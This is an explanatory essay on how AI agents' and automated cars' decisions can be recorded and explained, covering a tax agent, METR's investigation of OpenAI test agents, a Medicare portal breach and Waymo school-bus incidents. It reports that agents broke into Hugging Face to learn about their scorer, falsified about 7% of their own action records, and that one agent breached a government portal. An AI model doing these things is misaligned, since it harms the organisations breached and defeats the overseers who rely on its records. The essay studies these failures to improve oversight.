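Nobody can rerun the egg farm's case with a different price without the original prices, invoices and delivery dates, and the version of the software that made the choice. If nobody stored these, the owner can't test the purchasing agent's explanation. The software company may also have replaced the agent's model by then, so the agent she asks may not be the one that made the decision.

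### Four steps from a decision to an explanation

Langley divides explanation into four steps. While an agent is choosing, it has to generate reasons by comparing the alternatives, and store those reasons in a form it can search later. When somebody asks about the decision, it has to retrieve the reasons relevant to the question and communicate them in terms the person understands, with no more detail than the answer requires.

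The illustrator's tax agent could fail at any of these. It might never have generated a reason for the $750, because a program can fill in a line of a form without comparing the claim with any alternative. Then it has no reason to store, and any explanation it gives her after the IRS letter arrives is composed after the fact. Partial reasons are also common. Langley describes agents for military missions, built between the 1990s and 2004, that recorded their decisions and answered what-if questions but didn't explain why one course of action was better than another.

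The agent might instead have weighed the deduction carefully and then lost its reasoning when the session ended. A language model has no access to a past session unless the software around it saves the text and supplies it again. Suppose the letter comes eighteen months later, after the company has changed models twice. The new model can read the return and suggest why someone might have claimed $750, but that would be a guess about another model's decision. If the company stored the old model's reasons, the new one can find and report them, though rerunning the case would still require the old model.

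Retrieval failures are harder to notice. If the agent has stored 4,000 entries in order of time, a search for "home office" may find the entry where it put $750 on the form but miss an earlier one where it decided not to ask the illustrator whether anyone else used the room. To prevent this, Langley wants agents to index their reasons when they store them, so that they can find the right entries for different kinds of question.

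An agent that fails at the last step either prints all 4,000 entries or gives the taxpayer an answer so short that it omits the entry she needed. Langley's limit on detail is sensible when she has a letter to answer, but it lets whoever writes the summary leave out an embarrassing fact, so she should be able to open the record behind the summary.

### A record for the home-office deduction

A decision record is what the software stores when an agent acts: the inputs, the options it considered, its reasons and permissions, what it did, and what resulted. This is what one might look like for the $750, in the version of the story in which the agent never asked about the room:

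| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action number | 2025-HO-03 | What happened |
| Action | 9 March 2026, 14:02:19: entered $750 on line 30 of Schedule C | What happened |
| Inputs | Floor plan in lease (back bedroom, 150 square feet); four emails that mention a studio | What happened |
| Software | Versions of the language model, the tax rules and the standing instructions | What happened |
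| Instruction | Client, 2 March: prepare the return and claim every deduction she qualifies for | Who allowed it |
| Permissions | May read email, bank statements and lease; may fill in a draft; may not file | Who allowed it |
| Approval | Client signed the whole return on 2 April; nobody showed her this entry separately | Who allowed it |
| Rule applied | Client must use the space regularly and exclusively for business | Why it was chosen |
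| Support for the rule | Regular use: emails. Exclusive use: assumed, client not asked | Why it was chosen |
| Options | Flat rate; share of actual costs; no deduction; ask the client | Why it was chosen |
| Reason | Estimated chance that she qualifies 93%, minimum 90%. Flat rate used because the floor plan doesn't give the home's total area | Why it was chosen |
| Result | Return filed 2 April; IRS letter received 14 September 2027 | What happened |

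With a bare log, the illustrator would have seen little more than what the agent did. With this record, she can see that the agent assumed exclusive use, so she knows to check that before she replies to the IRS. She can also see that the agent didn't calculate her actual costs because it lacked one measurement, and that taking it might have saved her money.

The approval field matters if she and the company later argue about who should pay. Her signature covers the return, but the record shows that nobody pointed out the assumption to her. The company may therefore be reluctant to store this field, and a customer who wants it may have to insist on it before buying.

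The reasons an agent writes down at the time can still omit what drove its decision, as they did in the experiments with hints, so the record must also contain the inputs and software versions. An engineer can then delete the four emails from the inputs, run the same model again and see whether it still claims the deduction.

### Why a task with many steps needs a longer account

Suppose the illustrator moved in June, and early in its work the agent opened the lease for her old flat. Dozens of steps later, it multiplied 150 square feet by five dollars and entered the result. An accurate explanation of that last step would not reveal that the agent had used the wrong lease. To find the mistake, she has to trace the figure back to the lease.

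In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a common kind of AI explanation, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a single output. They applied it to two programs that sorted job advertisements into computing jobs and others. For the simpler program, the ranking of influential words changed little when the researchers altered the advertisements slightly. Such scores suit a program that makes one decision, but they don't show where a long task went wrong.

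The researchers then collected logs from agents built on two 2025 OpenAI models. One agent attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and the other attempted 33 tasks on the web. A third model, GPT-5, checked each log for six types of fault without access to the outcome. In the airline tasks, the agent had lost track of the current state in 53% of the failed runs but only 19% of the successful ones. It succeeded in 38% of the runs with this fault and 74% of the runs without it.

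These numbers are rough. The percentages imply 19 failed runs, although the paper elsewhere counts 22, and only two of the web tasks succeeded, which is too few to compare with the failures. The study also shows which faults accompany failure, not which ones cause it, so a list of an agent's errors is not enough to explain why it failed. For example, badly made requests to other software were more common in the successful airline runs than in the failed ones, presumably because the agent often recovered.

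Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an agent's explanation should come in a packet with the supporting evidence and some check on the explanation's reliability. For the illustrator, the packet would contain the reason for the $750, the lease it came from, and a check of whether the address on the lease matched the one on her return, which would have exposed the mistake even if she read nothing else.

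### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent gets its delivery data from a tracking agent that another company runs. The tracking agent records that three of the mill's deliveries came late because the bakery's loading dock was closed. It sends the purchasing agent only a summary, "3 late deliveries", and the purchasing agent lowers the mill's score. Both agents' logs are accurate, but the summary left out the reason for the delays, so the owner won't find it in the purchasing agent's log.

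An opinion column in Observer describes a hypothetical case of the same problem in medicine. One agent helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, a third checks and dispenses it, and the patient gets the wrong drug. Each company's log shows that its own agent did its job, but no log shows what the agents passed to one another. The columnist thinks incentives are a bigger obstacle than engineering, since a record of the handoff also shows who is to blame. The columnist expects pressure to keep such records to come from the businesses that buy agents and carry the liability, as insurers and buyers once demanded maintenance records for aircraft.

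In the bakery example, both companies would have to store the message under a shared reference number, along with what the sender left out and what the recipient checked. The tracking agent could still shorten its report, but the owner could trace the "3" back to the closed dock.

Sharing an agent can also give people access to data they are not allowed to see. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance, the work of controlling how an organisation uses AI, at companies that were rapidly adding agents. One of them, who worked in healthcare, described an employee who is allowed to see patients' medical records and builds an agent with the same access. If she shares the agent with a colleague without that access, he can get the records by asking it. The log would show an agent opening files it had permission to open,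 so it would also have to record who asked for them to reveal the problem.

Others worried about chains of agents in which a company's agent deals with a supplier's agent that has access to a system the company has never heard of. They wanted an inventory of the agents in use and their owners, a card listing each agent's permissions, and a map of the connections between agents. For individual decisions, they valued traces of an agent's reasoning and tool use more than ordinary logs of inputs and outputs, and they wanted to know which permissions were active when each decision was made.

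Elsayed and Jones combined the interviews with a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. About 76% rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80% said the same of automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. The survey measured what executives say they want, not whether it works. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and they don't say how they found the respondents. The practitioners also speak for companies that use agents, and nothing on their list would help the miller find out why his orders stopped.

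### How investigators learned why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the agents' motives, mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

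The agents' task was to exploit weaknesses in software, and an automated scorer would judge the results. Their messages and reasoning suggested that they broke into Hugging Face to find information about the scorer. From their actions alone, an investigator might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they already knew how to produce the code that was supposed to prove success. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code, although OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check.

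Removing the impossible tasks might have done more to discourage these agents than hiding the answers better, which would have done little.

METR couldn't ask the main model about any of this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, so METR had to rely on what the company had stored. Before this investigation began, METR had proposed that outside investigators be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators could then test an explanation by changing details of the case and running the model again, which they can't do with stored text alone.

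The records had gaps. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so METR had to estimate it. To check how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

More seriously, the agents had learned to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that differed from what the agent had really done. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious trials, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. An agent's record is much stronger evidence if the company stores it where the agent can't alter it, and if another system, such as the server that received the command, keeps its own record.

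### What affected parties find out

An investigator with a thousand transcripts can reconstruct a great deal, but the miller has no transcripts, so he needs to be told that an agent made the decision, which decision it was and where he can object. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) looked for provisions for giving people this information in 63 public documents about AI agents. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded which controls a reader could clearly see in each document.

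| Control | Documents that clearly described it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 |
| A pause for review before an important action | 6 |
| A check independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one document described a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about how to design AI in general so that people can contest it, not about an actual agent. Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, but few described how those people would get notice or a number to identify the action.

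The counts don't measure how common these controls are in practice. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of detail, only one person did the main coding, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Research papers also have little reason to describe a complaints process. Still, an unpublished process is of little use to someone who wants to challenge an agent's action.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend deriving different views from one record. At the bakery, an engineer would see every step and an auditor the permissions and versions. The miller would see only the action that concerned him, the reason given for it, the company responsible and how to get it reviewed, all under the same action number. Two sentences would be enough to tell him that the bakery's purchasing system stopped his orders because three deliveries were late, and that he can reply to the owner quoting number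 4471. Such a notice would have restored much of what he lost when software replaced the human buyer, and he would have told the owner about the loading dock the same day.

The Australian government also learned late that an agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent broke in on 19 June 2026, Australian time, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

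Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

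So the record existed for up to 54 days before OpenAI noted what was in it, and another 29 days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. Better logging would not have shortened either delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts". A company needs time to check, since a false alarm also makes work for the recipient. But the agency could have investigated its own server in the meantime, and it compared its logs with OpenAI's account once it knew. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October and said it was better to inform people even with partial information.

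### What developers ask their models to disclose

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including what the models should tell people. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI extended its equivalent, the Model Spec, to cover agents in September 2025.

OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on the limits of a long task before it begins, such as which side effects are acceptable and when the model should stop and ask. Anthropic wants Claude to raise doubts before starting a job instead of abandoning it halfway, and suggests that the best time to ask for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action.

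Anthropic pays particular attention to handoffs between agents during the work. If an agent without the authority to approve an action tells Claude that somebody has approved it, Claude should treat this as a report of an approval, not as the approval itself. Anthropic also wants Claude's written reasoning to reflect what really drives its behaviour. OpenAI puts more weight on staying within the agreed limits and keeping side effects small.

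OpenAI expects the model to tell users afterwards about any actions that might surprise them if they found out later. By that test, the tax agent should have told the illustrator that it had assumed nobody else used her back bedroom. Anthropic asks Claude to report dangerous unauthorised behaviour by itself or another AI, even if nobody asks. That would cover an agent that broke into a government portal, but hardly an unverified assumption about a bedroom. For such assumptions, Anthropic relies on its general rules about honesty and sharing useful information.

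Both documents mainly cover a model's duties to the people it works for, so neither gives the miller a right to be notified. They also describe how developers want models to behave, and models may behave differently. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their task. A company that relied on such agents to report themselves would have learned little, which is another reason to keep records outside the agents' control.

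### Privacy, storage and logs that nobody reads

The tax agent read the illustrator's email to find four messages about a studio. If the company stores everything the agent read, it also keeps her clients' addresses, her bank details and perhaps a message from her doctor. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can become a form of surveillance, and they recommend limits on what a company keeps, for how long, and who may see it. The record above needs only the relevant lines of the four emails and a reference to the originals in her account.

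Deleting the originals can make later questions impossible to answer, and nobody knows in advance which facts those questions will depend on. If the illustrator deletes them, an engineer can no longer check whether the agent overlooked a fifth email about her sister's visits. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short record for as long as the IRS might ask about the return, keep the full transcript for a few months, and stop the deletion if a dispute begins.

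Short records cost almost nothing to store. At 2 kilobytes each, 100 records for each of a million returns would take up 200 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop. Full transcripts are much larger, and reading them costs more than storing them. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, mostly to have AI agents read the transcripts. Those agents made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while, and they often sided with the agent whose transcript they were reading.

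No company will spend that much on every tax return. But a company doesn't have to read every record if software can search for the few that need attention. The tax company could have its software stop whenever an entry depends on a legal condition that the agent assumed without asking. Then in March, before she signed anything, the illustrator would get a question about her back bedroom.

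## Driving: explaining what an automated car did

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, hinged signs that mean other drivers must wait, were extended from its side. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, then drove past the bus while the arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

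The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to one of the company's remote assistants, who advise its cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car set off, followed by a car behind it.

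### Dividing the error between car, assistant and company

NTSB calls these findings preliminary and hasn't yet named a probable cause, but they already narrow down who did what.

The car behaved correctly until the remote assistant replied. It stopped, and its question shows that the software had at least detected a possible school bus with its signals on. It then wrongly drove off while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice, so the assistant wasn't driving, and the software moved the car using that advice.

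The assistant gave a wrong answer, and the published record doesn't include the reason. The picture may have been blurred or late, or the assistant may have misread the question. A problem with the picture would call for a better video link, while a misreading would call for training or a clearer question.

Waymo designed the exchange, and the question it allowed the car to send was flawed. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. Waymo also let the car drive on after a single reply, even though it had stopped for a good reason. The company could have required a second opinion, or made the car wait while its cameras still detected a stop arm.

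Engineers could check this division of blame with a counterfactual test, replaying the car's sensor data from that morning and changing only the reply. If the car waits when the reply is "Yes", the assistant's answer was decisive. If it drives off anyway, the assistant's mistake made no difference and the engineers should look for a fault in the software.

The exact wording of the car's question to the assistant matters, because news outlets have already misreported the incident. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) puts the car behind the bus, and Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026) reports that the assistant mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Texas drivers must stop for the signals whether or not they can see a child. If the car had asked about children, Waymo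 would have built it to ask the wrong question and would bear more of the blame.

### A recall that explained one fault

Waymo had already announced a fix for cars that passed stopped school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a television station showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a stopped bus. The car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

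In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

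This explanation meets most of the standards described in earlier sections. It names an input, a rule and a conflict between two aims, in words that a parent could follow. Waymo also had some evidence for it beyond its plausibility, because the rule about blocking was older than the August release and the behaviour appeared only after that release. The remedy follows directly from the explanation, since the new software no longer prioritises clearing the road over staying stopped for a school bus.

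Waymo's chronology in the NHTSA filing shows how quickly a company can fix a fault once it knows the cause. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a stop arm. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed the fix on all the cars between 5 and 17 November.

But the explanation never covered every incident. Waymo attributed 12 citations to this fault. It had received 20 in Austin alone by 1 December, according to a school-district spokesman in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). At least eight therefore had a different cause or one that Waymo hadn't yet established.

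In a letter dated 20 November, the Austin Independent School District counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses, but the district's spokesman told CBS News that the company refused.

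The fix probably did some good. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 incidents when NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. That is three more in about seven and a half weeks, including the winter holiday, compared with 1.5 a week in the autumn. The incident of 12 January shows why the fix wasn't enough. That car left because it had requested advice and received a wrong answer, not because it had calculated that it was in the way, so changing its rule about blocking buses wouldn't have corrected the answer.

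NTSB lists a later incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query will also examine what caused these later incidents.

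The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the public version of the filing hides the total. Without that total and the number of buses the cars met, outsiders can't calculate whether the rate rose or fell. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer, when few school buses run, and a car is cited only if somebody catches it.

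### What a regulator can demand

The investigation also shows what a forum with legal powers can ask for. On 3 December 2025, before the January incident, the agency sent Waymo the 12 requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, it asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it, and all video of any remote assistance. It also asked for a reconstruction showing the car's planned paths and its predictions of where other road users would go.

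In one request, the regulator also asked Waymo for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to each collision or possible violation. If the video didn't fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. So the regulator wanted evidence it could use to check Waymo's explanation.

According to the letter, Waymo could face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million, if it refuses to answer. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* puts tickets for passing a bus in Austin at $300 each, so 20 of them would come to $6,000. For a company of Waymo's size, the penalties for refusing to explain are a stronger deterrent than the fines for the original offence.

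### Whether a good safety record is enough

When CBS News asked about the investigation, Waymo cited its overall record, a claimed fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. In NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. By November 2026, according to Head Topics, the figure for serious-injury crashes had risen to 95%.

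Waymo makes such comparisons by dividing its cars' crashes by the miles they drove without a human driver. It compares this rate with one for human drivers in the same cities, calculated mainly from police reports and adjusted for the streets where its cars operate. The company's researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. NPR notes that independent analyses by a news website and a newsletter supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

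The method has limits. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the researchers have to estimate how many are missing from the human figures. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern brakes, and a passenger might prefer a comparison with a sober driver in a new car. Serious crashes are rare, which makes the percentages for them less certain. The automated cars are still unlikely to be more dangerous than people overall, because their advantage is big enough to remain even if the estimates contain fairly large errors.

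But the comparison could not have revealed the school-bus fault, because it counts crashes and these cars didn't crash. Waymo found its first case by monitoring its fleet, and bus-mounted cameras recorded the ones in Austin. Even if a car had hit a child, the overall percentage would hardly have changed. The record also includes miles driven on older software. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or about 18 million miles at two million a week, and the fleet had already driven more than 100 million miles by then.

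A fleet can therefore be much safer than people in general and still handle one situation badly. Human drivers often break the school-bus laws too. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, cites a survey that estimated that drivers in the US illegally passed school buses about 39.3 million times in a year, and on East Oltorf Street five other vehicles passed the same bus. But an automated car, unlike those drivers, shares its software with thousands of others, so the whole fleet can repeat the same mistake.

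Waymo has also defended its car in a single crash by comparing it with a human driver. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and left her with minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that in its computer model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the car reacted better than an attentive person would have. But the comparison starts with both drivers at 17 mph, and a careful person might have been going more slowly past a line of parents dropping off children. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into, among other things, whether the car was cautious enough.

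### Building an account from the car's parts

The explanations so far came from engineers who studied the cars' records. In a project called "The Car Can Explain", researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted the car to produce its own explanations. Leilani Gilpin developed the idea in her 2020 doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection through Explanations*.

Gilpin treats a car as a group of parts with different jobs. One part identifies objects from camera images, another measures distances with lasers, and another plans the car's movements. Each part has a monitor that uses rules and everyday knowledge to check whether the part's output is reasonable, and gives its reasons in a shared symbolic language. For example, if the camera system labels something in the road a mailbox and reports that it is crossing the street, the monitor can flag the report as unreasonable because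 mailboxes don't move.

When the parts disagree, a program that Gilpin calls an explanation synthesizer weighs their reasons by a fixed order of priorities, with safety above comfort and efficiency. It builds a tree that places each conclusion above the reasons that support it. An engineer can trace a conclusion down to the sensor reading that supports it, or ask what would have happened if one reading had been different.

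One of her simulated cases was modelled on a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and so failed to predict her path. A system like Gilpin's could discount the changing labels and rely on the steadier laser data, which showed a large object moving into the lane.

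If such a system had been running in Austin, its tree might have put the cameras' "stop arm extended" next to the assistant's "signals not active". The conflict would have been visible before the car moved, and the car could have waited. The same structure would help with another Waymo recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company wrote that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. The first is a planning fault and the second a perception fault, and an account built from the car's parts should show whether one or both occurred in each incident.

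The approach has two main weaknesses. First, a monitor can report that the camera system changed its output but not why, because the reason lies inside a neural network. Second, the approach needs a car with separate parts that exchange meaningful messages, and some newer systems use one large network to turn camera images almost directly into a path. Gilpin tested her full architecture in simulation, so how it would handle the many small disagreements between the car's parts in ordinary traffic is also unclear.

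### Writing a reason alongside the path

The chip company Nvidia uses a different approach in its Alpamayo models, starting with Alpamayo-R1, which it described in a 2025 paper. The model receives camera images and the car's recent movements. It writes a short reason for the car's next action, such as slowing down because a cyclist is moving into the lane, and then produces a path for the next few seconds.

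Nvidia first had to teach the model what counts as a good reason. Human annotators and AI systems went through recorded drives, picked the moments when the driver made a decision, and linked each decision to its cause. They could cite only what was visible before the decision. This excluded vague remarks about driving carefully and reasons that relied on hindsight.

A model trained on such examples can still write that it will stop, yet plan a path straight through the junction. Nvidia therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program rewards the better ones. For one reward, the program converts the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compares them with the actions in the text. The model gets 1 point if both the speed and the steering match, and 0 otherwise. A separate AI model grades the quality of the reasoning, and a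 further reward favours paths close to those human drivers took.

Nvidia reported that this training improved agreement between the model's stated reasons and its planned paths by 37% and the quality grade by 45%. In difficult cases, the full model also planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only paths. These are the company's own results, but they suggest that learning to write reasons can help a car drive better.

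Agreement between the text and the path doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the path. Suppose the car slows for a red light, but the reason given in the text is a cyclist. Both the text and the path include braking, so the program awards the point. The quality grader might notice the light, but if there is a cyclist near the lane, the explanation will look sensible. The model produces the text before the path and can use it in planning, so the text may well have some influence on the path. But the planner also receives the camera images and could rely on those alone.

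A researcher could run two further experiments. The first would edit the cyclist out of the video but leave the red light, to see whether the car still brakes. The second would keep the original video and replace the written reason with "the road is clear, keep going". If the car's path doesn't change, the text had little effect on it. In a safe car, the text should perhaps affect the path only partly, since one bad sentence shouldn't make the car run a red light. Something close to that happened in Austin, where a car acted on a one-word reply despite a pair of stop arms.

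### What withheld accounts have cost

A regulator can't use a truthful explanation it never receives. This was the problem after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 involving a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

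Engineers hired by Cruise later explained the second movement. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side-on collision, was designed to clear the lane after one, and had lost track of where the woman was. Another driver was largely responsible for the first impact, but the dragging, which Cruise failed to mention, resulted from the car's own decision to move.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the staff had meant to show the dragging through the video and never described it aloud, but that a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written crash report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

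The fines were modest compared with the damage to Cruise's business. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise also stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other senior managers and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the concealment was at most part of the reason.

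Tesla's best-known case concerns Autopilot, a system that assists a human driver, who remains responsible. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

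Their lawyers wanted the data the car had recorded around the crash. Tesla said for years that it didn't have the data. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had been clumsy but hadn't deliberately hidden anything. With the data, the plaintiffs could argue from what Autopilot had detected instead of relying on McGee's memory of a moment when he wasn't looking.

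In August 2025 the jury put a third of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Nobody can tell how much of the punitive award, if any, reflected the missing data, because the jury also heard that Tesla had oversold Autopilot. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, but Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so the $243 million may not be final.

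Tesla has also kept explanations from the public by legal means. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to NHTSA with a written narrative, but they can ask the agency to keep the narrative confidential. Tesla routinely did this for its robotaxis, so the public database showed only a notice in place of the narrative. The narratives became public in May 2026.

A Waymo report from January 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, illustrates what readers can miss without the narrative. Its summary fields record property damage, no reported injury and a speed of 0 mph. A reader who had only those fields would probably conclude that the car was blameless. The narrative adds that the car had stopped partly in a traffic lane to drop off a passenger, and that the car and a passing bus collided. The bus driver may still have been at fault, but a reader can now ask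 whether the car should have stopped there.

### What the law requires companies to keep and disclose

The main rules on data concentrate on crashes, and on whether the automated system was in control.

| Rule | What sets it off | What the company must keep or report |
|---|---|---|
| US standing general order on crash reporting (2021, revised 2025) | A crash with the automated system in use | A report to NHTSA with a narrative, within five days for the most serious crashes |
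| US rule on event data recorders | An impact, if the car has a recorder | Speed, braking and similar data from the last seconds |
| California vehicle code | A collision in autonomous mode | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before, kept for three years |
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane-keeping | A change of control, an emergency manoeuvre, a failure or a collision | The type of event and its time |

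The UN rule applies in countries that have adopted it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, but not in the US. Its main purpose is to settle whether the person or the system was driving. It doesn't require the car to store a reason for its actions. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed broader draft rules for automated driving, which would also require manufacturers to argue that their systems are safe and to monitor them in use.

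The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more emphasis on honesty. It makes a company responsible for how each authorised self-driving car behaves, and lets regulators require that company to collect and share information. Giving false safety information or withholding it can be a crime, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is badly injured. Under such a law, Cruise's managers might have faced prosecution. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Much of the detail on data still has to be set out in regulations, and the government plans to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

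The American rules apply only when there is a crash, so they didn't cover the cars that passed school buses in Austin. NHTSA had to use its general power to demand information, and it knew to ask only because somebody had filmed a car passing a school bus.

The father who broke his wrist when the driverless taxi braked would also struggle to find out why it did. The taxi hit nothing, so the company wouldn't have to report the event under the standing order or, in California, keep 30 seconds of sensor data. An event data recorder typically saves its data when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, and even hard braking on a dry road changes it by only about 5 km/h in that time. A car under the UN rule might store the time an emergency manoeuvre began, which would confirm that it happened. To learn whether the taxi braked for a dog or a shadow, he would need to request the company's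 own logs before it deleted them.

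## Taxes: explaining a return that an AI agent prepared

The father with the broken wrist has to ask a company why its car braked, but questions about a tax return go to the client, even if an AI agent made every entry. The illustrator signed her return, and Wood (2026) points out in *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research* that Americans sign their returns under penalties of perjury. The IRS's *Dirty Dozen tax scams for 2026* (2026) warns that taxpayers are legally responsible for what they file even when a "ghost" preparer did the work and refused to sign.

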